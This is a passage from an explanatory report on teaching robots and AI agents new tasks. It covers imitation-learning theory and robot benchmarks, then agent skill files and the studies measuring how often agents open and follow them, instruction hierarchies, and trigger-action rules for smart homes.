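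Neither company's guide gives a success rate, and press accounts describe individual trials. The Tom's Guide reviewer found recording very easy but did not report how many runs were correct or incorrect. Her experience is evidence that a user can complete a recording, but it provides little evidence of how often the resulting skills work.

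## Teaching robots by demonstration

A recording of office work can become a skill file because its steps have names, such as opening a message or adding a row, but most of the movements in folding a towel have no names. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that language under-specifies physical tasks. "Put away the groceries" leaves out exactly where the milk goes and how the owner likes the labels arranged, whereas one demonstration on the same robot would show how to move at every instant.

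Robot researchers therefore often use demonstrations to train a learned policy, a function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Today the policy is usually a large neural network. Because a network has no written steps, a user can't read through it and delete a wrong one, as she could with a skill file. She has to judge it mainly by what the robot does.

### Guiding, remote control and video

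A user can demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The motors offer little resistance while the user moves the arm, and sensors record the angle of every joint. This method needs little equipment, but the user's hands appear in the camera images, so these images differ from the ones the robot will receive when it works alone.

Remote operation keeps the person out of the camera's view. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of robot policies, used a different control device for each of four robots. For the SO-101, a low-cost arm, the operator moves a second "leader" arm and the robot follows. A two-armed robot called YAM has a similar device, and operators control the Franka research arm and the G1 humanoid with virtual-reality equipment. The recording pairs the camera images at each instant with a command to the joints. For YAM, the command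 has 14 numbers, one for each of the six joints and the gripper on each arm.

Video is the easiest to collect. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the budget at a billion dollars over a year. But a video contains no joint commands, and a human hand differs from a gripper. The start-up Sunday Robotics has people wear gloves with sensors instead. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), the gloves cost about $200 to make and match the robot's hands in shape and sensor layout.

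### Fitting a policy to the recording

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which treats every recorded instant as a question with a known answer. The question is the state, meaning what the robot's cameras and joint sensors register, and the answer is the action the demonstrator took. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the training objective in this form:

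π̂ = arg min over π in Π of E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with s drawn from d(π\*)

- π is a candidate policy, and Π is the set of all policies that training could produce, such as every possible setting of one network's weights.
- π\* is the demonstrator's own policy, and d(π\*) is the distribution of states that arise while the demonstrator is in control.
- ℓ(s, π) is the loss, which measures how far the candidate's action in state s is from the demonstrator's.
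- E is the average over those states, "arg min" picks the candidate with the smallest average, and π̂ is that candidate.

Training averages the loss over the recorded instants. If the demonstrator turned the wrist by 10 degrees at one instant and the policy would turn it by 12, the squared loss for that instant is (12 − 10)² = 4.

Behavioural cloning selects the policy that best fits all the demonstrations, so one clumsy demonstration shifts the policy only a little, whereas a single faulty example can leave a version space empty. However, the cloning objective does not measure whether the robot completes the task. A policy that grasps a mug can have almost the same loss as one that closes the gripper a few millimetres short.

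### How a small mistake grows

The average in the objective covers only states that the demonstrator reached. Once the robot is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose it reaches slightly too far to the left and knocks the mug over. The demonstrator never knocked it over, so no recording shows a mug on its side. The policy still produces an action, but its training included no examples of this state, and the action may lead to a state even less like those in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

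Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the policy's error rate on the demonstrator's states. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10, the equivalent of ten completely failed steps per run. Roughly one run in ten contains a mistake. If a mistake ruins everything after it, such a run loses about half its steps, which averages to five lost steps per run across all runs. The bound is twice that, and it rises to 40 for a task of 200 steps.

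Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner influence which states the expert demonstrates in. In 2011, Ross and colleagues presented a simpler method based on this idea, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The system first trains a policy on ordinary expert demonstrations. The robot then runs this policy, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each state it reaches, including those caused by its mistakes, such as knocking over a mug. The system adds these actions to the data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

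For DAgger, the bound becomes, apart from a constant,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

The new symbol u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10, and a task twice as long only doubles this to 0.2. But u is small only when mistakes are recoverable. An expert can set a fallen mug upright but cannot undo a broken one. In the worst case u grows with T, so the result again grows with the square of T. The error rate is also now measured on the states the robot reaches by itself, where 0.001 may be harder to achieve.

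Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The expert was a human steering in Super Tux Kart and a planning program in Super Mario Bros. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both. Steering is easy to correct because the expert has only one number to change. A person can't work out 14 joint positions by looking at a picture of a robot, so someone teaching a robot at home would more likely have to take over the controls whenever the robot went wrong.

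### When longer tasks need not be harder

The bound in *Efficient Reductions* grows with the square of task length because it adds up errors step by step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, considered whole runs instead. If n demonstrations make it unlikely that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, and a run with a departure adds a penalty of at most T, the task length, then the expected penalty is at most proportional to T × log |Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This bound grows linearly with task length even though nobody corrects the robot.

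This result has four conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it assigned to the demonstrator's action. The same policy must apply at every step, so that all parts of a demonstration help to train it. The set Π must contain the demonstrator's policy, and the demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, DAgger-style corrections bring no further improvement in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learned policy did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

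People rarely meet the last condition, since someone reaching for the same mug twice will move a little differently each time. Foster and colleagues find that the square is unavoidable in general when demonstrators vary, although a condition similar to recoverability can remove it. Their result therefore weakens the case against plain cloning, but it guarantees little for users whose demonstrations vary.

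Robots raise another difficulty because their movements are continuous. A joint can turn by 10 degrees or by 10.01, so a policy that sets angles is nearly always slightly off, while one that chooses among a few buttons can match the demonstrator exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, the error during use exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grew by 5 percent per step would reach 13 millimetres after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200.

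This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out if nobody interferes. The proof constructs two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose actions would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates the experts destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors then grow.

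The result applies to policies that respond to each state with one smoothly varying action, possibly with some fixed noise. Many current robot policies work differently. Some use action chunking, choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before observing the state again, while diffusion policies generate an action by refining random noise. In simulations of a deliberately difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further. They also prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. A user may therefore help the robot more by varying her movements than by repeating one perfect motion. Exponential growth is a worst case, and the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments, which also had continuous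 actions, showed no sign of it.

### The brake light and the brake

A policy can copy the demonstrator almost perfectly and still respond to the wrong part of the image. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can get a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well.

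To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. The policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. But when the policies performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed altogether. Their reanalysis of an earlier driving experiment shows the same pattern. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better than one without them, but it drove only 54 percent as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

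More recordings of careful driving would not necessarily help, because the light and the brake go together in all of them, so the learner needs another way to separate the two. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the input features, then search for the right subset among the 2ⁿ possible for n features (1,024 for ten). Their system either asks the expert about states where the candidates disagree most or tries candidates out and compares how well they perform. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, while trying candidates out requires a score for each attempt.

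*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the common case in which a policy repeats the previous action, and its method needs no further trials. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state and uses the results to hide misleading features. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert was responding to, but it tests the method on only two simple control systems. Of these remedies, changing the starting arrangement is the easiest for an end user to adopt. If she always puts the mug to the left of the kettle, the recordings fit both "reach for the mug" and "reach to the left of the kettle", and moving the mug rules out the second.

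### Many goals behind one behaviour

Suppose a woman shows her robot how to put away clean mugs by placing each one on the lower shelf. She may want them within a child's reach, or she may be keeping the upper shelf for glasses. Both goals lead to the same movements until the lower shelf is full. The robot should then leave the next mug on the counter if she is reserving the upper shelf, but it could use that shelf if she merely prefers the lower one. A cloned policy contains no explicit goal that could determine where the mug should go.

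Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind a demonstration. It looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions usually fit. One of them scores every situation zero, which makes all behaviour equally good. They suggest choosing a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which, like the ranking in Flash Fill, is a guess about intent.

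*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that even unlimited demonstrations cannot distinguish between two reward functions that lead to exactly the same expert behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless as long as both functions also lead to the same result wherever the robot will work. For one class of problems, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve it by using demonstrations of the same goal in sufficiently different environments. In the kitchen, the woman would have to demonstrate with a full lower shelf or state the rule in a sentence, as the clerk did with her invoices.

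### How many demonstrations a new task takes

General-purpose robot models need less teaching because their developers have already trained them on large collections of data, including recordings of many other tasks. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a few demonstrations, adapts them to a new task.

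Nguyen and colleagues gave five such models the same 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks and ran 25 trials per task. If each demonstration takes a minute, 100 take an hour and forty minutes, plus the time to put the objects back. GR00T N1.7 had the highest average success rate on the SO-101, at 82 percent, and π0.5 had the highest on the Franka arm (84 percent) and YAM (94 percent). Success on the Franka arm varied widely. No model completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid.

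| Task on the Franka arm | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 4% | 68% | 28% | 0% | 20% |
| Put a mug on a coaster | 12% | 100% | 56% | 0% | 48% |
| Open a drawer | 64% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a holder | 76% | 76% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a towel in a basket | 56% | 96% | 100% | 80% | 36% |

LingBot had a perfect score on the drawer but never got the marker into its holder, a failure that a user could not have predicted from the drawer result. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers recorded the demonstrations with the same robot and in the same place as the tests.

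In a second set of trials, the robots received only written instructions, for tasks that evaluators made up at 124 sites. The researchers tested the five models and three general AI systems, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any of six kinds of task. The two sets of trials used different tasks, so the gap in success rates does not measure exactly how much 100 demonstrations help, but it suggests that written instructions alone are still a poor way to teach a robot a new physical task.

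A single demonstration can be enough if the robot then practises. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tuned the generalist policy π0.5 on one demonstration, then used trial and error to train a small additional policy that adjusts the robot's movements. On two real tasks, placing blocks in containers and putting a knife and a toy donut on a plate, average success rose from 33.5 percent after the demonstration to 73.5 percent after practice, with only 15 trials per task. Practice took five to six hours on the plate task. It also requires a way to tell the robot whether each attempt succeeded and to reset the scene.

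The skill remained narrow. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects in simulation, average success on five tasks fell from 89 percent to zero. This could be because the policy had learned to reach for a place rather than an object, but they suggest that the new layout may require handling the objects differently. For larger shifts in position, gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice recovered most of the benefit of 50 demonstrations.

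Teaching a robot a new task can also erase an old one. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that when a model was fine-tuned only on demonstrations of picking things up, its success rate at putting them down fell to zero. Adding recordings of the model's own attempts, including many failures, preserved other skills and raised its success rate at picking up cubes from 65 to 90 percent. A robot's owner might not notice such a loss until she next asks the robot to do the old task.

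### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make beds. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. A comparable model without prior training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out that the robots had practised these tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the figures came from the company and had not been independently peer reviewed.

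Sunday Robotics claims a 99.1 percent success rate for its robot Memo in unfamiliar homes, also by its own count, but only for folding laundry. Memo is still learning to vacuum, fasten zippers and make coffee, and the company does not yet consider it reliable at these tasks. The range from 13 to 99 percent largely reflects how much the developer knew about the tasks beforehand. The low figure comes from tasks that evaluators invented on the spot, the middle one from three tasks the developer had trained for, and the high one from a single task it had concentrated on.

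People without robotics training can supply demonstrations. Figure pays them to film their chores, and anyone who can fold a shirt can demonstrate it wearing a sensor glove. But their data trains a model whose tasks the company chooses. No resident taught the robot a task of their own in either company's home tests, so the results do not show how well an end user's demonstrations would work. 1X, another maker of home robots, plans to rely on its own staff or other experts for tasks its NEO robot does not know. According to Market Business News, owners can schedule a session in which an expert supervises the robot remotely.

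## Written instructions and skill files

Researchers wanted people to be able to teach machines by instruction before language models made this common. *Interactive Task Learning* (2017), by John Laird and colleagues, described the aim as a machine that learns a new task, including its goal and rules, through natural interaction with a person. Laird's system, Rosie, translated a teacher's sentences into explicit goals and rules that it could run.

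A language model does no such translation. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes

P(next token | instructions, task, answer so far)

Everything to the right of the bar is the model's context, the text it has as input. An instruction works by changing these probabilities. "Above 1,000 euros, ask the manager" makes a message to the manager far more likely when the context also contains an invoice for 1,400 euros. A spreadsheet formula would evaluate the comparison and branch on the result, but no part of this system does so. The model can therefore fail to apply the instruction, or treat this invoice as an exception.

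### What a skill file contains

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* defines a skill as a folder built around the SKILL.md file. This file begins with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. (Anthropic's help page for end users allows only 200 characters for the description.) The body of the file holds the instructions, and the folder can also contain reference documents, templates and scripts. The clerk's file might look like this:

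```
---
name: enter-invoices
description: Enter supplier invoices from e-mail into the invoice
  spreadsheet. Use when the user asks to enter or record an invoice.
---
1. Open the message. Find the date, the supplier and the total with tax.
2. If the supplier's name is unclear, look it up in SUPPLIERS.md.
3. If the total is more than 1,000 euros, write to the manager and wait
   for approval. Otherwise go straight to step 4.
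4. Add the date, supplier and total to the next empty row.
5. Compare the new row with the invoice and report any difference.
```

This settles some questions that her recording left open. The total includes tax, an invoice for exactly 1,000 euros needs no approval, and a larger one stays out of the spreadsheet until the manager answers.

The agent loads a skill in three stages. When it starts, it receives only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill. If the clerk then types "Enter the new invoice from Acme", the request fits the description, so the agent opens SKILL.md and reads the five steps into its context. It opens SUPPLIERS.md only if it can't identify the supplier. Nothing executes a skill as code except for its scripts, which the agent runs as ordinary programs, seeing only their output. A script could therefore compare the total with 1,000 reliably, if the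 agent runs it and passes it the right amount.

Now suppose she types "Go through this morning's mail and deal with anything routine". The request doesn't mention invoices. The agent may load the skill when it reaches one, or it may simply add the row, because it already knows how to fill in a spreadsheet. If it skips the skill, it never reads the approval rule in the body, so an invoice for 1,400 euros goes in without the manager's approval. The clerk could make this less likely by adding "also when an invoice turns up among other mail" to the description. She could also ask for the skill by name, which *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) calls explicit activation.

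### Why agents leave skills unopened

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, measured how often agents miss the skills they need. For every task, the researchers installed the right skills and added up to 1,000 unrelated ones from a public market. Three open-weight models attempted each task three times. The table shows the results for 86 tasks.

| Unrelated skills installed | Needed skills that agents opened | Runs in which they opened none |
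|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% |

Agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list, they picked 73.9 percent of the needed ones, even with 1,000 unrelated skills present. They had trouble choosing when they also had to read files and solve the task.

Much of the problem came from the descriptions of the unrelated skills rather than from the length of the list alone. When Liu and colleagues replaced the unrelated skills' names, descriptions and locations with placeholders of about the same length on ten of the tasks, the share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 18.6 to 63.9 percent. Selecting skills in a separate step before the task also helped, although this step can leave out a skill that the agent later needs.

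Task success fell much less than skill use. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 went from opening 81.3 percent of the needed skills to 30.9 percent, while its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent. A strong model can often finish a job without the skill. That helps someone whose skill explains how to do a task, but not the clerk, whose skill contains an office rule that the model can't work out for itself. She also can't tell from a correct row in the spreadsheet whether the agent read her file.

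The choice of model matters too. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested skills for auditing programs that run on blockchains. Some set-ups never opened a skill, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex opened one in all 40 audits and was the only set-up whose results improved much.

Agents can also open a skill file and still fail to use it correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0 percent of the cases where they had one. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition or relied on an assumption that no longer held.

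### How much a good skill helps

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of whether skills improve results. It has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task comes with skills that people wrote or selected for that kind of work, and a program that checks the result. The skills may describe a method but must not contain the answer. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. They ran each combination on every task three times with the skills and three times without.

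The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 12.6 in office work, where the agents already passed 40.5 percent of the trials without skills. The skills lowered average results on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked, and others steered the agent away from a better method of its own.

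An ordinary user would probably see smaller gains, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter on their own quality score.

They also had three of the combinations write their own skills. One session of the agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with only that skill.

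| Set-up | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. These figures come from the June 2026 version of the benchmark. Other studies still quote results from an earlier version, where curated skills gave a gain of 16.2 points and self-written ones gave no measurable benefit, rather than a loss.

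Badly written instructions explain only part of the loss. In ten of the twelve Codex or Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never looked at the skill. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the task itself needed. Bad content did contribute to the loss in some runs. One skill stated as fact that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and both agents that used it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, which weakens this example.

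SkillsBench did not test skills drafted from a screen recording, which fall somewhere between the self-written and the curated ones.

Length seems to matter as well. Tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points and those with medium-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the longest documentation gained 0.7. The longest group had only five tasks, and they were not the same tasks as in the other groups, so length may not be the cause. Still, the result gives the clerk no reason to expand her five steps into a long document.

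### What people publish

Users can also download skills written by others. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both the SkillsBench skills and alternatives from public markets (*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*). They explicitly told the agents to use the skills, which made the agents less likely to leave a skill unread.

The benchmark's own skills improved the average result in all nine combinations of model and harness. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the gain was 11.9 points, compared with 19.7 in SkillsBench. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. With only three runs per task in each condition, chance must account for some of these splits, but individual runs show that the effect can be real. For one exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the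 task in all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 solved it every time with the same skills, in one run by switching to a simpler method when the recommended one failed.

For 23 tasks, Cheng and colleagues also retrieved the five most relevant skills from the markets. In 16 of 69 comparisons, the top-ranked skill did worse than at least one of the others. For a task that involved cleaning laboratory data, the top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter that required the user to know the unit of each value, but working out the units was part of the task. When Cheng and colleagues instead ranked skills by how many of the task's required operations they supported, the top-ranked skill's pass rate was 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points higher. A user who compares skills by their descriptions alone can easily choose one that seems relevant but doesn't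 do what the task requires.

Many published skills also have poor descriptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, checked 138,133 public files and found at least one defect in 91.8 percent. That figure includes trivial faults, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. More seriously, 52.3 percent did not explain when to use the skill. In a simple keyword search, skills with sound descriptions came up first 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for skills with faulty ones. This difference is modest, and it could be larger or smaller for agents, which do not choose skills by keyword search.

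Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, looked more closely at 238 files from popular repositories. They collected 26 pieces of advice from online guides and had software, mostly a language model, check whether each file followed them. The average file failed to follow 10.5 of them, and only one followed them all. The most common fault, found in 94 percent of files and also in the clerk's, was having no warning against skipping required steps. In addition, 77 percent gave the agent no way to ask a person for help, and 69 percent had no step for checking the result. Authors rarely fixed such faults later. Hong and colleagues did not test whether following the advice makes agents perform better, so their count is better evidence that the files depart from the advice than that they work badly.

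### How non-experts write instructions

Most of the people who publish skills on code-sharing sites are probably developers. The best-known study of people without experience in instructing language models is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, which Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues published in 2023. They asked ten people to improve a cooking chatbot with a no-code tool. The participants tried changes as they thought of them and did not test them systematically. Many judged whether an instruction worked from a single conversation. Participants also wrote as if to another person, and preferred to explain what they wanted even when an example would have worked better.

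The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, and current models are much better at following a plain explanation. But better models don't remove people's habit of stopping after one success, and may even encourage it, since the first try is now more likely to succeed. Anthropic advises users to try a new skill with several differently worded requests and to check Claude's displayed thinking to confirm that it loads the skill. The clerk should include a request that doesn't mention invoices, as well as one invoice above her limit and one below it.

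### What happens as instructions multiply

After a few months, the clerk's file may have grown from one rule to thirty. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them with probability

P(all) = pⁿ

If a model follows each rule 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow every rule in about 60 percent of its answers when there are ten rules, and in about 21 percent when there are thirty. Real errors are not fully independent, but a model that seems reliable on each rule can still break at least one in most of its answers.

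It is difficult to measure fairly how well models follow many instructions, because longer sets of instructions often come with harder tasks. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) therefore added different numbers of instructions to the same tasks and used a program to check whether each instruction was followed. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that with ten instructions, only 21.3 percent of answers followed all of them. When a language model did the checking, the figure was 65.7 percent. An agent's report that it followed every rule in a skill file therefore deserves some doubt.

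Other tests use many more instructions. In IFScale, a 2025 test, a model has to write a business report that includes every word on a given list. With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included only 68 percent of them. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. With long lists, most errors were omissions, which are hard for a user to notice because nothing in the output marks where a rule should have applied.

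*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested whether the format and position of rules could help models follow them, using between 10 and 160 rules. According to Kutomanov, the number of rules mattered most. At 80 rules, practically every answer from all five models broke at least one rule, whatever the format. Some models did better with the rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), and others with the rules in the user's message.

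Models also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation gets longer. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test of 50-turn conversations, accuracy on a single instruction fell by more than 11 percent between the first turn and the last, and with several instructions at once it fell by more than 38 percent. Repeating the instructions at the end of the input helped considerably in two other studies that Kutomanov reviews.

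Most of these tests use short, artificial rules that a program can check, and many of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well handle more. AgentIF, another 2025 test, used long instructions from real agent applications, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30 percent of them. The test covered conditional rules ("if this, then that"), and the clerk's approval rule is of this kind. She would do well to keep it in its own short file rather than in a long list of preferences.

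### Whose instruction wins

Besides the clerk's rules, the model has rules that its maker trained it to follow and, usually, a system prompt from the business that deploys it. These can conflict. For example, her employer's system prompt might require approval for every invoice above 500 euros, while her skill file sets the limit at 1,000.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules override those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's override the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules are only defaults, which developers and users can change. The employer here is in the position of the developer, so the limit should be 500 euros.

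Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reaches the same answer less rigidly. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators", the businesses that deploy Claude, and then users, but this is not a strict ranking. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot make it work against their basic interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. A lower approval limit is an ordinary business rule, so Claude should follow it.

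Both documents describe what the companies train their models to do. When the agent processes an invoice for 700 euros, the two limits are still only text in its context, and the model can follow the wrong one. IHEval, a benchmark from early 2025, tested models on conflicting instructions of different rank. All the models did much worse than when the instructions agreed, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly. Models have improved since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

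Skill files seldom help the model with such conflicts. Only 1.3 percent of the files Hong and colleagues studied contained any guidance on which instruction should take priority. The clerk could add a line telling the agent to use the lower limit if it finds two. Her employer, who may never see her file, can be sure the agent follows the 500-euro limit only if software outside the model checks the amount.

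## Rules and goals that users write for homes and robots

A language model can read an approval limit and still not apply it. Trigger-action rules avoid this problem because ordinary software checks the trigger and carries out the action. If a homeowner writes "if the front door opens, turn on the hall light", the software does exactly that, even if she meant something else.

People find the trigger-action format easy to learn. By 2015, millions of people used IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that connects one trigger with one action. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) summarises a 2014 study in which Ur and colleagues asked people what they wanted a smart home to do. Every wish that required programming fitted the trigger-action format. With an interface that allowed several triggers and actions per rule, people wrote about 80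 percent of a given set of rules correctly. Huang and Cakmak then asked whether people understand when their rules will act.

### An opening door and an open door

An event, such as a door opening, happens at a single moment, and a state, such as the door being open, lasts for a while. More expressive rule systems distinguish them with the form "IF event WHILE state THEN action". Everyday language often doesn't distinguish them, but the difference can change what a rule does.

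Suppose a rule turns on the lights if the homeowner arrives home and the time is between 6 and 11 pm. One evening she gets home at 5 pm and later goes out for a short walk.

| Time | What happens | "Arrives home" as an event | "Arrives home" taken to mean "is at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | She gets home | Lights stay off | Lights stay off |
| 6 pm | The evening period begins | Lights stay off | Lights come on |
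| 8 pm | She returns from her walk | Lights come on | Lights are already on |
| 11 pm | The period ends | Lights stay on | Lights stay on |

Huang and Cakmak showed this rule to 42 people and asked what would happen after an arrival at 5 pm. Only 24 said the lights would not come on, which is the answer that follows from the event. Eight expected them to come on at 6 pm, and ten at any time between 6 and 11 pm.

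The same confusion affects the rules people write. The participants were asked to write a rule that would e-mail them whenever they got to work on time for a 9 am start. Half of them wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". That rule joins two events, so it triggers only if the person arrives at exactly 9 am, and anyone who is early gets no e-mail. Only 12 of the 42 wrote a correct rule, such as one that checks at 9 am whether the person is at work.

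People also disagree about how actions end. Sending an e-mail is over at once and a coffee machine stops by itself, but a light stays on until something turns it off. In an earlier survey of 60 people, Huang and Cakmak found that people expected the lights to stay on in 56 percent of answers when an event triggered them, and in 33 percent when a state such as rain did. Many people apparently assume that "if it is raining, turn the lights on" also turns them off when the rain stops. In the second study, 42 participants had to keep a thermostat off except in cold weather. Thirty-three wrote the rule that turns it on, but only six of those also wrote one to turn it off.

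Nobody in the second study had used IFTTT, so experienced users may do better. But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still describes non-programmers as often mixing up events and states.

Such bugs are also hard to spot in a finished rule. Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) identified ten classes of bug, involving control flow, timing and mistaken expectations, in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of them faulty, and asked what each would do. For most classes, people predicted a rule's behaviour less accurately when it contained the bug.

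### Two sensible rules and a wet floor

Rules that are correct on their own can still cause trouble together. Suppose the home owner has two rules for her bedroom window:

- If it begins to rain, close the window.
- If the bedroom gets warmer than 25 degrees, open the window.

At 3 pm it begins to rain and the window closes. With the window shut, the room warms, and when it passes 25 degrees at 3:40 pm, the window opens and the rain comes in. The rain rule doesn't close the window again, because it triggers only when rain begins, and this rain began forty minutes earlier.

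Users can find such problems by trying the rules out before using them. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) introduces EUDebug, a tool that highlights possible problems in a set of rules and simulates the rules step by step. A study with 15 people suggested that EUDebug helps users find and understand these problems, but users still have to work out the corrections themselves.

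Alternatively, the home owner can state what she wanted from the start, which is that the window should be closed whenever it is raining. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, expresses this as

G(rain → closed)

- "rain" is true at every moment when it is raining.
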